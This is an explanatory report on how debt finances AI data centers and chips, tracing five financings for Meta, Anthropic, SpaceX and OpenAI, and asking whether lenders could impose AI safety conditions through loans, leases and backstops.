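# Debt Finance for AI Data Centers and Whether Lenders Could Require Safety Conditions

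## How borrowed money pays for AI data centers

An AI data center is a building full of specialised chips that AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Some developers own their data centers, while others rent from a hyperscaler or a neocloud. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and technology companies, including Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out computing power for AI.

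Through 2024 the largest technology companies paid for most of their investment out of their own income. *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* (Stefan Hepp, Chicago Booth) reports that five of them invested about $380 billion in 2025 and projects roughly double that in 2026, which puts their spending on course to exceed the cash from their operations. In *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), S&P Global Ratings expects the six largest hyperscalers together to have negative free operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, meaning they will invest more cash than their operations generate. The difference has to come from savings, shareholders or lenders, and lenders now supply a good deal of it.

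Banks that have adopted the Equator Principles, a voluntary framework for lending to large projects, already ask borrowers to meet environmental and social standards. In theory, lenders could do something similar for AI safety, which here means preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems and excludes the credit risk, energy use and water use that lenders already examine. A safety condition is a financing term that requires conduct meant to prevent such harm, beyond what repayment requires. Lender leverage is a lender's ability to change the behavior of a borrower, or of someone the borrower contracts with, by granting, pricing, conditioning or refusing credit. Lenders' leverage over AI developers depends partly on what the money buys and who has to repay it.

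### Buildings, power and chips

Financing for a data center can cover the land and building, the power equipment, and the chips and servers. Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* (2026) estimates AI investment in roughly the same categories, with a 2026 baseline of $232 billion for data centers, $39 billion for power and $494 billion for computing hardware. These figures include spending from all sources, not just debt.

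Lawyers and bankers call the land, structure, cooling and grid connection the "shell", and the chips, servers and racks the "core". In an ordinary cloud data center, the landlord builds the shell and the tenant brings its own core, so the landlord's lenders don't finance the chips. AI data centers often work differently. According to a guide on Mondaq, a legal and business briefings website, the owner of an AI data center needs to own both and sell computing power directly, and the core is worth almost four times as much as the shell. The ratio in Goldman's figures is nearer two to one, perhaps because a year's spending includes buildings whose chips are bought later.

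Power equipment costs the least but can hold up everything else. Moody's points out that a finished building may earn nothing until it has electricity. Once the power arrives, the site still needs testing and computers installed before it produces steady income. Many leases put this risk on the tenant, who owes rent from a fixed date or covers the cost of delay. Lenders to those projects can expect payment even if the grid connection is late.

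Chips are awkward collateral because they lose value so fast. The Mondaq guide gives the hardware a useful life of five years at most, and Hepp notes in the Chicago Booth article that faster chips displace older ones every two or three years and that nobody yet knows what a used one is worth. Suppose a lender advanced $100 million against chips and let the borrower repay the principal in equal parts over 15 years, as it might for a building. After five years the borrower would still owe about $67 million against equipment worth close to nothing. Chip lenders therefore want their money back within a few years, while lenders against the building can wait much longer, so two separate loans are often simpler than one. But separate loans cause disputes, since each group of lenders wants first claim on the rent and the right to take over the site if the borrower defaults.

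Lending for chips is likely to grow faster than lending for buildings. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau* (2026) reports that JPMorgan's strategists think chips could need four times as much financing as powered buildings by 2031. This shift toward chips may matter more for lenders' bargaining power than the dollar amounts do, because a company that replaces its chips every few years must also borrow again every few years, and lenders can ask for new terms with each loan.

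### Who lends, and what repays them

A corporate bond is a tradable loan to a whole company. Bond funds, insurers and pension funds buy it, and the company repays them out of its general income, regardless of how any single data center performs. Hepp counts about $520 billion of hyperscaler bonds outstanding, more than any other kind of AI debt he measured. In Goldman Sachs' *Will AI-Driven Corporate Debt Strain Credit Markets?*, the bank's Max Lukianchikov said that buyers were focused on yield, the return the bond pays, and not on credit risk. Investors who give little thought to default seem unlikely to ask how a company tests its AI models.

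Bank construction loans pay out in stages as a building goes up. The money usually comes from a syndicate, a group of lenders that share one loan on common terms. An unfinished building earns no rent, so a cheaper loan typically repays the banks once the site is open. Until then, the banks often require the sponsor, the company behind the project, to promise to finish the building and cover cost overruns. They also want to see a signed lease before they commit, so they often read the tenant's contract while they can still refuse to lend. Tenants want proof of power and permits before they sign, so the sponsor has to fund the project until then with its own money or with more expensive credit.

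Project finance is lending to a single project that repays the debt mainly from its own income. The borrower is a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company the sponsor creates for one transaction to own the assets, hold the contracts and owe the debt. According to a second guide on Mondaq, data center projects often borrow 60% to 80% of their cost this way. Banks, infrastructure funds and other institutions lend the money, and the SPV repays them from the tenant's rent. A construction loan to an SPV is usually also project finance. Hepp puts the combined total for project and data center finance at about $250 billion.

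Private credit means loans from investment funds and insurers instead of banks or public bond markets. It tends to be quicker and more flexible than a bank loan but to cost more. The term describes only the lender, so repayment may come from a company's general income, one tenant's rent or the resale of chips. Definitions vary a lot. The Financial Stability Board's *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) covers only direct lending by nonbanks to medium-sized companies, which would leave out many of the largest AI deals. By that definition, the whole market was between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion at the end of 2024. Hepp puts private credit to AI infrastructure at about $200 billion, which he describes as his own estimate and not an observed total.

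Asset-backed notes are bonds that an SPV repays from a particular set of assets, such as the rents from several working data centers. Insurers and pension funds buy many of them. The SPV usually sells the notes in slices called tranches, which have different interest rates. Holders of junior tranches are repaid after holders of senior ones, so they take losses first. Hepp finds roughly $60 billion of infrastructure and asset-backed securities, and about $35 billion that specialist computing companies have borrowed directly against chips and other assets.

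### A worked example

A hypothetical property company wants to build a data center for $1 billion. It creates an SPV, puts in $300 million of its own money and has the SPV borrow the other $700 million. An AI developer signs a ten-year lease at $120 million a year. Over the same ten years, the SPV owes its lenders about $90 million a year in interest and repayments. The rent covers that and leaves about $30 million a year for running costs and profit.

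The lenders also take collateral, which is property they may seize and sell if the borrower fails to pay. Here the collateral is the building and the SPV's right to the rent. In the second year, the AI developer runs out of cash and stops paying rent. The SPV has no other income and still owes $600 million. The best offer for the building is $400 million, which would leave the lenders $200 million short.

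Whether the lenders can recover the unpaid $200 million depends on recourse, the right to pursue a party's other assets for an unpaid debt. If they have full recourse to the property company, they can demand the $200 million from it. If they have no recourse, as is traditional in project finance, they bear the loss, and the property company loses only the $300 million it invested.

Suppose a chip supplier that wanted its products in use had promised the lenders at the start to cover up to $150 million of any such shortfall. This promise, called a backstop, would cut the lenders' loss to $50 million. A lender with a good backstop has less reason to care what the tenant does. The lenders would probably also have charged less interest from the start, because the supplier had taken on part of their risk. Something similar happened in June 2026 in a $35 billion chip financing for Anthropic, where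 Hepp reports that a promise from the chipmaker Broadcom let the senior lenders set a price close to Broadcom's own cost of borrowing.

The AI developer in the example signed a lease with the SPV but borrowed nothing and made no promise to the lenders. The lenders could therefore influence its conduct only through that lease or by refusing to fund the building.

### How much AI companies borrow

Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that JPMorgan's strategists put AI-focused companies' global issuance of investment-grade bonds (those in the upper band of credit ratings) at $368 billion in 2026 and expected $450 billion in 2027. Riskier "leveraged" borrowing is forecast to add $65 billion in 2027, and securitized products, which include asset-backed notes, another $25 billion to $35 billion.

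In July, Goldman Sachs forecast that five hyperscalers would sell roughly $250 billion of bonds in 2026 and $400 billion in 2027, as Murugaboopathy (2026) reported for Reuters. Four of the five had already sold about $194 billion by 7 July, compared with some $108 billion in all of 2025. Between 2020 and 2024, the five companies' US bond sales averaged only $28 billion a year, according to CNA's *Analysts revise AI hyperscaler debt forecasts after Amazon bond sale* (2026).

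Private loans are harder to track. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, reports that AI-related sectors accounted for 34% of private credit deals in 2025, up from an average of 17% over the previous five years. The figure comes from the OECD, and the Board does not specify whether it refers to the number of deals or their value. The 34% covers new deals rather than funds' existing holdings, and the Board considers the average private credit fund's exposure to AI still relatively small.

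Adding these numbers together would double-count hyperscaler bonds, which Goldman forecasts and JPMorgan includes in its broader investment-grade total. SBS's *내년 AI발 미 회사채 발행 2천800조 원…사상 최대*, a Korean report on JPMorgan's outlook for the US market in 2027, gives $225 billion from hyperscalers and $225 billion from data center and chip financing, for a total of $450 billion. JPMorgan's hyperscaler figure for 2027 is therefore far below Goldman's $400 billion. Bonds that hyperscalers sell in other currencies may explain some of the gap, but the two banks may also disagree.

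Broader counts give larger totals. Goldman Sachs' *How AI Debt Is Reshaping the Credit Market* (2026) counts nearly $500 billion of AI-related debt "so far in 2026", and Quartz (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of almost $570 billion for the full year. Hepp's amounts are debts outstanding, while the banks' amounts are new borrowing in a single year. Totals can be too large because banks lend to private credit funds that then lend the money on, so the same money can be counted twice. They can also be too small. Hepp's debt figures exclude about $675 billion of leases that S&P found hyperscalers had signed but not yet begun. All of these counts agree on the order of magnitude, hundreds of billions of dollars of new debt a year.

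### The argument for lender leverage

Borrowing on that scale does not by itself give lenders a say over AI safety. A company may borrow because debt is cheap and be able to manage without it. The kind of debt matters as well. When Meta sells a bond, the AI developer is the borrower and has made its promises directly to the lenders, but those lenders are a large and scattered group who can sell at any time. When an SPV borrows from a few banks, the lenders are easier to gather in one room, and the AI developer may be only a tenant. Any argument for lender leverage has to hold for the same loans all the way through. It has five premises:

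1. AI developers need debt. Without it, they or the companies that supply their computing power could not build as much, or as soon.
2. The terms of a loan can reach the AI developer, either because it is the borrower or because the borrower can put the requirement into a lease or another contract.
3. Lenders can write safety terms precisely enough for someone to check compliance, and can enforce them with a penalty they would really use.
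4. Enough lenders would hold to such terms that a developer who refused them could not easily get the money elsewhere.
5. Lenders have a reason to ask for safety terms, and the law leaves them free to do it.

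## Where the AI developer stands in five financings

A contract generally binds only the parties that sign it, so a lender's ability to bind the AI developer depends on how many contracts connect them. A direct loan to the developer involves one contract. If an SPV borrows the money and leases chips to the developer, there are two, the loan and the lease. Each additional company between them adds another.

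In five recent financings, the lenders are between one and three contracts away from the AI developer. Each additional contract makes it harder for a lender to require safety conditions. The company in the middle has to raise the conditions with its own customer, which may be its only customer. Enforcement has to pass through the same chain, because a lender can penalise its borrower but has no contract with anyone further down. If the borrower is an SPV whose only income is the developer's rent, the penalty falls first on a company that does not train models.

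### Meta as borrower and as tenant

In October 2025 Meta sold $30 billion of corporate bonds. The sale roughly doubled its debt, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Indian newspaper Mint. Meta owns what it buys with the money, and the deal involves no rent and no backstop. The lenders have a direct contract with the company that trains the models, so a safety condition in that contract could cover everything Meta does, in any data center.

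Of the lenders in this comparison, Meta's bond investors have the most direct link to the developer, but they have very little time to use it. Meta receives all the money when it sells the bonds, so investors have no later payment to withhold. Any condition would have to be in the terms from the start. If investors didn't ask for one then, they would have to wait for Meta's next bond sale.

The same month, Meta financed Hyperion, a giant data center in Louisiana, through an SPV called Beignet Investor, which borrowed about $27 billion by issuing notes due in 2049. Pimco, a bond fund manager, bought $18 billion of them. Quinn Emanuel's *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a law firm's survey of the legal risks in these deals, lists BlackRock and Apollo among the other lenders. Blue Owl, an investment firm, put in about $3 billion for 80% of the venture, and Meta kept 20% in return for the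 $1.3 billion it had already spent. Beignet owns the data center and rents it to Meta, and the rent covers the payments on the notes and Blue Owl's dividends.

Meta can leave the lease every four years. According to Mint, this right keeps the lease from counting as a long-term liability on Meta's balance sheet. Few lenders would accept notes that last more than two decades when the tenant can leave that early, so Meta also gave the investors a guarantee. If Meta leaves, Blue Owl sells the site, repays the noteholders first and then recovers its own investment with a modest profit. Meta pays any shortfall. Suppose Beignet still owes the noteholders $25 billion when Meta leaves, Blue Owl's claim is $4 billion and the site sells for $18 billion. The noteholders receive the whole $18 billion, and Meta pays the remaining $11 billion owed to them and Blue Owl. Quinn Emanuel, citing Meta's annual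 report, says Meta could owe at most $28 billion under the guarantee and has recorded no liability for it.

Two contracts, the notes and the lease, separate Hyperion's lenders from Meta. The guarantee links them more directly, because in it Meta itself promises to make those investors whole. Hyperion may even be a better place than Meta's corporate bonds to ask for a safety condition, because one buyer took two-thirds of the notes. A buyer that large can negotiate terms before it commits, which thousands of scattered bondholders cannot easily do. However, Meta could use its exit right to leave the lease within four years if it disliked a term, though leaving might cost it billions of dollars.

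### Anthropic's chips and the buildings that house them

Anthropic borrowed nothing in the financing for its chips. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the deal. Apollo-managed funds, Blackstone and several global banks committed $34.5 billion of debt to an SPV called AI XPV Platform. AI XPV buys racks of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the debt. Two contracts, the loan and the lease, again link the lenders to the developer.

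The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive. Payments average roughly $2.2 billion, and some $24 billion is due out by summer 2027. The staging keeps the debt roughly in line with the equipment that the lenders could seize. It would also suit a safety condition, because a lender that still holds most of the money can refuse the next payment, though only on grounds already in the contract. Epoch AI describes the payouts as following the delivery of racks and does not mention any condition on Anthropic's behavior.

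Broadcom's backstop covers $30 billion of the debt, in senior tranches of $6 billion and $24 billion. It does not cover the other $4.5 billion, a junior tranche that pays a higher interest rate. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. If AI XPV then owed the senior lenders $20 billion and the junior lenders $3 billion, and the racks sold for $12 billion, the senior lenders would receive the $12 billion and Broadcom would pay them the remaining $8 billion. The junior lenders would lose their $3 billion. Broadcom's total exposure is reportedly capped at $29 billion, so even in the worst case the senior lenders are covered for nearly all their money.

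More contracts separate Anthropic from the lenders financing the buildings that will house those racks. Project companies at five sites have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers for Anthropic, and the tenant at each site is Fluidstack, a neocloud. At Lake Mariner in upstate New York, for example, companies sponsored by TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner, borrowed $3.2 billion from bond investors and will own the buildings. Fluidstack pays them rent under a ten-year lease, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for help in deploying and operating the equipment. To reach Anthropic, a lender's requirement would have to pass through three contracts: the bond agreement, the lease, and Fluidstack's agreement with Anthropic.

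Google backs Fluidstack's rent at Lake Mariner. Quinn Emanuel explains that if Fluidstack defaults or becomes insolvent, Google will either pay a termination fee or take over the leases. In return, Google received rights to buy up to 14% of TeraWulf. The bondholders have no contract with Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying Fluidstack, they would lose nothing as long as Fluidstack or Google kept paying the rent, so they have little reason to want a contract with Anthropic.

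The chip financing is therefore the better starting point for someone who wants lenders to influence Anthropic. Similar deals are also likely to follow. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe this one as the first on a platform that they hope will finance more than 20 gigawatts of chips through 2028 for several AI developers, including OpenAI. If later deals copy the first lease, a safety clause in that lease would reach each new developer with little extra effort. Later deals could just as easily copy a lease that lacked the clause, and the sponsors could then point to earlier deals that had closed without it.

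### SpaceX's chips

SpaceX became an AI developer in February 2026, when it absorbed xAI, the company that makes the Grok models. In November, Apollo and Goldman Sachs announced about $44 billion of notes to pay for Nvidia chips that SpaceX will lease. The borrower is Saturn Funding Trust, a special-purpose vehicle. CNA lists BlackRock, Goldman Sachs Asset Management and accounts that KKR advises as the anchor lenders.

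Accounts differ on who owns the chips. UA.News' *Space company SpaceX raises $44 billion for Nvidia chips through SPV*, relaying CNBC, describes a trust that passes the money to a second company, which buys the chips and leases them to SpaceX. That would make three contracts: the notes, the arrangement between the trust and that company, and the lease. 聯合新聞網's *SpaceX發債320億美元買輝達晶片 銀行先設防*, a Taiwanese report, names the trust itself as the buyer, which would leave only the notes and the lease. CNBC's version fits better with SpaceX's October filing. According to the summary in Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Financing Deal With Apollo*, the filing describes a company managed by Apollo that buys the equipment and leases it out. The difference may not matter much in practice, because Apollo led the financing and a company it manages has little reason to keep the lenders' terms out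 of the lease.

The total is also unclear. UA.News reports that the trust planned to issue $40.2 billion of securities, including $27.2 billion of senior Class A notes and $2.4 billion of Class B notes, which left $10.6 billion for everything else. Investors then asked for more than was on offer, and Apollo and Goldman Sachs enlarged the deal. TechRadar's *SpaceX secures $44 billion funding deal* lists tranches of $25.17 billion, $4.4 billion and $2.564 billion. They total about $32.1 billion, which is $2.5 billion more than was planned for Classes A and B.

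About $11.9 billion of the $44 billion remains, and much of it is probably a bank loan. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the Financial Times had described a plan for roughly $10 billion of bank loans and $30 billion of investment-grade debt. *SpaceX Anleihe* (on the German finance site AktienCheck) also mentions a senior secured loan, along with junior classes of notes whose size it does not give. The larger note sale would account for about $2.5 billion of the $3.8 billion gap between the two totals. A bigger loan, more junior notes or money from outside the trust could explain the other $1.3 billion.

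All the lenders depend on SpaceX's rent. The lease contains a "hell or high water" clause, which obliges SpaceX to pay even if the chips break down or a natural disaster strikes. According to *SpaceX Anleihe*, the rent is 5% of the cost of each batch of equipment plus interest on the balance. If that amount is due every quarter, twenty payments over five years repay the whole cost. No supplier has promised to step in if SpaceX fails to pay. Moody's has stressed that the noteholders are exposed to a single company, SpaceX. That exposure gives them good reason to study the company closely.

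The lenders did try to control what SpaceX does with the chips. SpaceX hopes to build data centers in orbit, and a lender cannot repossess a chip from a satellite. El Cronista's *El sueño espacial de Musk choca con sus prestamistas*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the lenders sought a clause to keep the chips on Earth, but that it is unclear whether the final documents contain one. SpaceX said it planned to use the chips on the ground. Morales (2026), in *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal*, also warns that the lease may lack a written guarantee.

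A ban on launching the chips would protect repayment, so it is not a safety condition. It would still limit how an AI developer uses its computing power, and the lenders thought it reasonable to ask for such a limit in a financing. If SpaceX refused, the outcome is discouraging for safety conditions. The lenders would have provided $44 billion without a term that protected their own collateral, so they seem unlikely to insist on one that protects other people.

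Investors in the SpaceX notes also have fewer chances to insist on safety conditions than Anthropic's lenders, because they pay everything at the start, according to Világgazdaság's *A SpaceX 44 milliárd dolláros chipügylete mintát adhat az egész AI-iparnak* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The money sits in a separate account, partly in short-term government debt, until the chips arrive. Corporate bond investors like this arrangement because they can trade the notes from the first day, whereas staged payouts restricted early trading in Anthropic's deal. A safety condition on the release of money from the account is possible in theory, but investors who hear bad news can sell their notes more easily than they can pursue a dispute with SpaceX.

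### OpenAI behind Oracle

Vantage Data Centers is building two campuses for OpenAI's use, one in Texas and one in Wisconsin, with $38 billion of project finance loans. Vantage is the landlord, and its projects borrow the money. JPMorgan and Mitsubishi UFJ, a Japanese bank, lead the lending syndicate. Oracle, the software and cloud company, pays the rent under a 15-year lease. OpenAI buys its computing power from Oracle under a separate $300 billion agreement.

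Three contracts therefore separate the lenders from OpenAI, as many as at Lake Mariner. The arrangement exists partly because OpenAI is a weak borrower. Mint reports that, as a start-up, OpenAI could not have borrowed the money itself, and that Oracle's credit rating is low for a technology giant. The lenders rely on the buildings and Oracle's lease. Banks later struggled to sell parts of the loans to other institutions because loans for OpenAI's data centers counted toward lenders' internal limits on exposure to Oracle, according to Hindustan Times' *Oracle’s Deluge of AI Debt Pushes Wall Street to the Limit*.

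Hindustan Times calls OpenAI a "subtenant", while Mint calls it the "end user". The difference could affect whether a safety condition applies to OpenAI. A subtenant takes over some of the tenant's right to occupy the building, and a landlord can often require the tenant to get its consent before subletting. A customer that only buys computing power doesn't occupy the building, so a rule about subletting might not apply to it.

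Vantage may not even have the right to approve subtenants. KBRA (2026), a credit rating agency, rated $14 billion of notes for another Oracle site, in Michigan, and counted Oracle's limited rights to end the leases among the deal's strengths. According to KBRA's preliminary rating, those leases allow Oracle to sublet, and it needs the landlord's consent only if the subtenant is an affiliate of the landlord. If the Texas and Wisconsin leases are similar, Vantage can't refuse a subtenant because of how that company handles AI safety, and Vantage's lenders can't require it to.

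The Texas and Wisconsin loans fall due after five years, so Vantage will have to repay or replace them long before Oracle's lease ends. New lenders could ask for new terms then, but Vantage cannot change a signed lease without Oracle's agreement, and Oracle would need OpenAI's agreement in turn. Lenders who came in before Oracle signed had the best chance of influencing OpenAI. More than 50 lenders joined the loans, according to Hindustan Times, and they would have had to agree on what to ask for.

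### How far a lender's terms can travel

The table compares the five financings and also includes Lake Mariner, because Anthropic is further removed from the lenders there than in its chip financing.

| Financing | Lenders | Borrower | Owner of the assets | Who pays rent | Backstop | Contracts from lender to developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's bonds, $30 billion | Bond investors | Meta | Meta | Nobody; Meta repays the bonds | None | 1 |
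| Hyperion, about $27 billion | Pimco, BlackRock, Apollo and others | Beignet Investor | Beignet Investor (Blue Owl 80%, Meta 20%) | Meta | Meta | 2 |
| Anthropic's chips, $34.5 billion | Apollo-managed funds, Blackstone, global banks | AI XPV Platform | AI XPV Platform | Anthropic | Broadcom, for $30 billion | 2 |
| Lake Mariner, $3.2 billion | Bond investors | TeraWulf's project companies | TeraWulf's project companies | Fluidstack | Google, if Fluidstack defaults | 3 |
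| SpaceX's chips, about $44 billion | BlackRock, Goldman Sachs Asset Management, KKR-advised accounts and others | Saturn Funding Trust | Probably a separate Apollo-managed company | SpaceX | None reported | 3, or 2 if the trust owns the chips |
| Texas and Wisconsin, $38 billion | More than 50 lenders, led by JPMorgan and Mitsubishi UFJ | Vantage's projects | Vantage's projects | Oracle | None reported | 3 |

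Lenders have the most influence over an AI developer when it signs the financing or the lease. Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX do so in the main deals here, but OpenAI doesn't. The number of contracts between lender and developer is only a rough guide to that influence, since SpaceX's chips may involve as many contracts as OpenAI's data centers. The companies between SpaceX and its lenders exist only for the deal, so they would have had no other business to protect by refusing a clause the lenders insisted on before lending.

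Oracle and Fluidstack, by contrast, have other customers and other plans, and they compete to supply AI developers. A neocloud that demands safety promises may lose the contract to one that doesn't. Lenders can still try to impose conditions on the developer through a flow-down clause, which obliges a borrower to put a requirement into its own contracts. Vantage would have to pass the requirement to Oracle, and Oracle to OpenAI. Oracle or OpenAI could refuse, and the lenders would then have to decide whether to give up the deal.

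A short chain can also end at a company that doesn't develop the models, because large groups often sign leases through subsidiaries. In SpaceX's earlier chip leases from Valor, an investment firm, the tenant was an xAI subsidiary called CTC, and SpaceX guaranteed close to $20 billion of payments, according to SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing (Fortune, 2026). Oracle's Michigan leases also have a subsidiary as tenant and the parent as guarantor. This protects a lender that only cares about the rent, but a rent guarantee doesn't oblige the parent to test models. If only CTC promised to test models before release, and another company in the group trained them, CTC could not keep that promise.

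The company using the chips can also change. SpaceX has said that the new chips will power Grok and serve its cloud customers. If it rents some of them to another AI developer, the lenders will be one contract further from the company running the models, with SpaceX in between. A loan condition on SpaceX's own models would not apply to that developer.

Conversely, a developer can do the risky work on equipment that the lenders never financed. If Anthropic's lease required safety tests for any model it trained on AI XPV's racks, Anthropic could train the model on other chips and use the racks only to answer customers' questions. To prevent that, the lenders would need a promise about Anthropic's conduct as a whole. Anthropic could give such a promise in a lease as easily as Meta could in a bond, because both sign for themselves. But it would probably resist, because the owner of some of the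 chips it uses would then have a say over all of its models.

### What a backstop does to lenders' attention

A lender with a guarantor loses money only if the developer stops paying, the collateral falls short and the guarantor fails to make up the difference. If a lender sees a 10% chance of the developer defaulting and expects to lose 40% of its money in a default, its expected loss is 4%. Suppose a guarantor then promises to cover the whole shortfall and has a 1% chance of failing. If the two failures are unrelated, the lender loses money in one case out of a thousand, and its expected loss drops to 0.04%. A close study of the developer, which could have saved the lender a lot of money without the guarantee, could then save it almost nothing.

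The real effect is smaller, because a slump that ruined an AI developer would also hurt its chip suppliers. But this gives lenders more reason to examine those suppliers and no additional reason to ask how the developer tests its models.

Anthropic's chip financing fits this pattern. The senior lenders provided $30 billion of the $34.5 billion and depend heavily on Broadcom. The junior lenders provided 13% of the money and lose first if Anthropic stops paying, so they have the strongest financial reason to investigate Anthropic. Epoch AI reads their willingness to lend as a sign that investors will take direct exposure to Anthropic. That reading is fair, but those investors asked for more interest, and higher interest compensates a lender for risk without changing what the developer does.

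Lake Mariner shows that lenders can face substantial risk even with a backstop. Quinn Emanuel reports that rating agencies rated the bonds below investment grade despite Google's support. Google's promise takes effect only when each lease begins, and until then the bondholders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. Epoch AI's author suspects that investors were also pricing in construction delays and the limits of Google's promise. The bondholders had reason to watch TeraWulf, Fluidstack and Google, but still not Anthropic.

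Hyperion is the exception because the developer, Meta, is also the guarantor. The notes have a credit rating one step below Meta's own, so the rating agency evidently considered them close to Meta's debt. Even so, buyers received 6.58% interest when a comparable Meta bond yielded about 5.5%. They had to examine Meta more closely than a holder of Meta's own bonds would, because they needed to know when it could leave and what it would then owe. But these questions are about Meta's finances, and a lender can answer them without learning anything about Meta's models.

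When lenders rely on a guarantor instead of the developer, the guarantor gains some of the leverage. Broadcom stands to lose up to $29 billion if Anthropic fails, and it can take over the lease if Anthropic stops paying. It could have asked for safety conditions in return for its guarantee, and Anthropic would have had to take the request seriously. Google could have done the same with Fluidstack. But both companies gave these guarantees because they profit when AI developers install more TPUs, so they have a commercial reason to keep the conditions light. Google also makes models that compete with Anthropic's, so Anthropic might suspect that a safety demand from Google was an attempt to slow it down.

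A guarantor may also object to safety conditions that come from the lenders. Suppose Anthropic's lenders wanted the right to declare a default after a serious safety breach, even if Anthropic had paid its rent on time. A default could force a sale of the racks, and Broadcom would owe the senior lenders any shortfall. Broadcom agreed to cover the risk that Anthropic runs out of money, and the new condition would add the risk that lenders disapprove of Anthropic's conduct. Broadcom would probably refuse, charge more, or demand the final say over when a breach counts as a default, so the lenders would have to persuade Broadcom as well as Anthropic.

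## How much AI developers depend on lenders

Saying that AI developers depend on lenders could mean that they use borrowed money, that they could not carry out their plans without it, or that they could not replace the particular lenders who would ask for safety conditions. The five financings show only that developers use debt. Lenders have leverage only over developers that would struggle to replace them, because even a company that needs debt can turn away a lender whose terms it dislikes if another will lend on otherwise similar terms.

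The cost of switching lenders sets a rough limit on lenders' leverage over a developer. Suppose one group of lenders offers a developer $10 billion at 6% with a safety condition, and another group offers the same amount at 8% without one. Refusing the condition would cost the developer $200 million a year in extra interest. The developer would have good reason to accept if it expected the condition to cost $50 million a year in testing and delays, but it would go to the other group if it expected a cost of $500 million. If the other group lowered its rate to 6.1%, refusing would cost only $10 million a year, so the first group could ask for very little.

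### The gap between cash and plans

Morgan Stanley's analysts project that big technology companies will spend $3 trillion on AI through 2028 but generate enough cash to cover only about half of it, according to Hindustan Times. Lenders and other investors would have to supply the remaining $1.5 trillion or so.

Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, reached a similar view. In January, the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) concluded that the planned investment was too large for companies to fund from their operations. In October, another bulletin, *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), reported that companies were financing a rising share of AI investment with long-term debt and off-balance-sheet arrangements.

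A November working paper by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su models an expansion in which debt pays for nearly 60% of the cost. Market Business News' *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread* notes that this share comes from the model, not a count of finished projects. The researchers also found that existing projects have substantial equity, which is owners' money that absorbs losses before lenders' money does.

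These figures all measure how much credit companies need to build what they currently plan. Without any credit, the big technology companies in Morgan Stanley's estimate could still spend about $1.5 trillion by 2028, but they would build less or build later. That would hurt a developer whose rivals kept building, but a hyperscaler could survive it and might prefer a delay to a loan condition that gave lenders a say over its models.

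Some borrowers sound more worried. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote that "the cash shortage is also going to be nuts next year" the day after investors agreed to lend $44 billion for the company's chips. IBTimes UK's *Investors Handed SpaceX $44 Billion for AI Chips* explains that he meant the wait between receiving chips and earning money from them, which he thought would add hundreds of billions of dollars to the industry's need for cash. He gave no calculation and named no company, but SpaceX will face the same wait when its chips arrive in 2027.

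### When banks had lent enough against Oracle

In late 2025 and early 2026, banks spent months trying to pass on parts of the $38 billion of Oracle-linked loans to Vantage. The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*, citing the Financial Times, reports that some banks tried to sell their loans at a discount to non-bank buyers. Vantage, however, said that all the banks that had underwritten the loans reached "successful syndication levels".

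The banks ran into difficulty because lenders had limits on their exposure to Oracle and too many projects relied on its rent, not because they objected to how OpenAI trained its models. Crusoe, another data center company, had borrowed about $10 billion for OpenAI's original site in Abilene, Texas, and Stack Infrastructure had raised about $18 billion for one in New Mexico. These loans and Vantage's came to about $66 billion, all of it dependent on rent from Oracle.

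These limits affected who got a data center. When Crusoe wanted to expand the Abilene site, lenders refused to finance the expansion with Oracle as the tenant, so Crusoe leased it to Microsoft and construction went ahead.

If lenders refused to finance a developer over safety, the developer could lose the site to a rival, and the effect on safety would depend on how careful the rival was. This makes refusal a poor way to slow AI development as a whole. It could still work as a threat against one developer, because losing a site to a competitor is worse for that developer than seeing nobody build there.

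The lenders' refusal worked at Abilene because many institutions were near their limits on exposure to Oracle at the same time, so they didn't need to coordinate. If only two or three banks had objected to the tenant's safety record, Crusoe could have asked the others.

Oracle's landlords also found money outside the banks. Some large banks stayed out of the Michigan project, so its developer, Related Digital, chose Bank of America to lead the financing, partly because that bank had lent less against Oracle. Related then decided to sell bonds instead of relying on construction loans, and Pimco was set to buy a large share. Oracle calmed lenders by announcing that it would raise about $50 billion in 2026 by selling new shares and bonds, but Morgan Stanley's credit analysts expected it to need to raise another $100 billion or more for 2027 and the first half of 2028.

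### The pullback of autumn 2026

In mid-September the BIS warned that investors were becoming more cautious about AI, but it saw "no signs of stress" overall, as The Standard's *BIS says global market AI momentum showing signs of vulnerability* reports. Conditions then worsened quickly, and in late October more than 30 bankers, fund managers and private equity executives told Bloomberg that raising money for data centers had become much harder than a few months earlier, according to Infobae's *Bancos e inversores frenan los préstamos para centros de datos de IA* (2026).

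On 9 November Reuters reported that banks and other credit investors were examining AI debt more closely. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back* quotes a finance lawyer, Chris Poggi, who told Reuters that debt investors' books "have become full". The Dutch bank ING put about $500 million of data center loans up for sale. On 13 November an American bank regulator warned banks about opaque funding arrangements and fast-depreciating hardware, according to *OCC Flags Credit Risks For Banks In AI Infrastructure Boom* (Hill, 2026).

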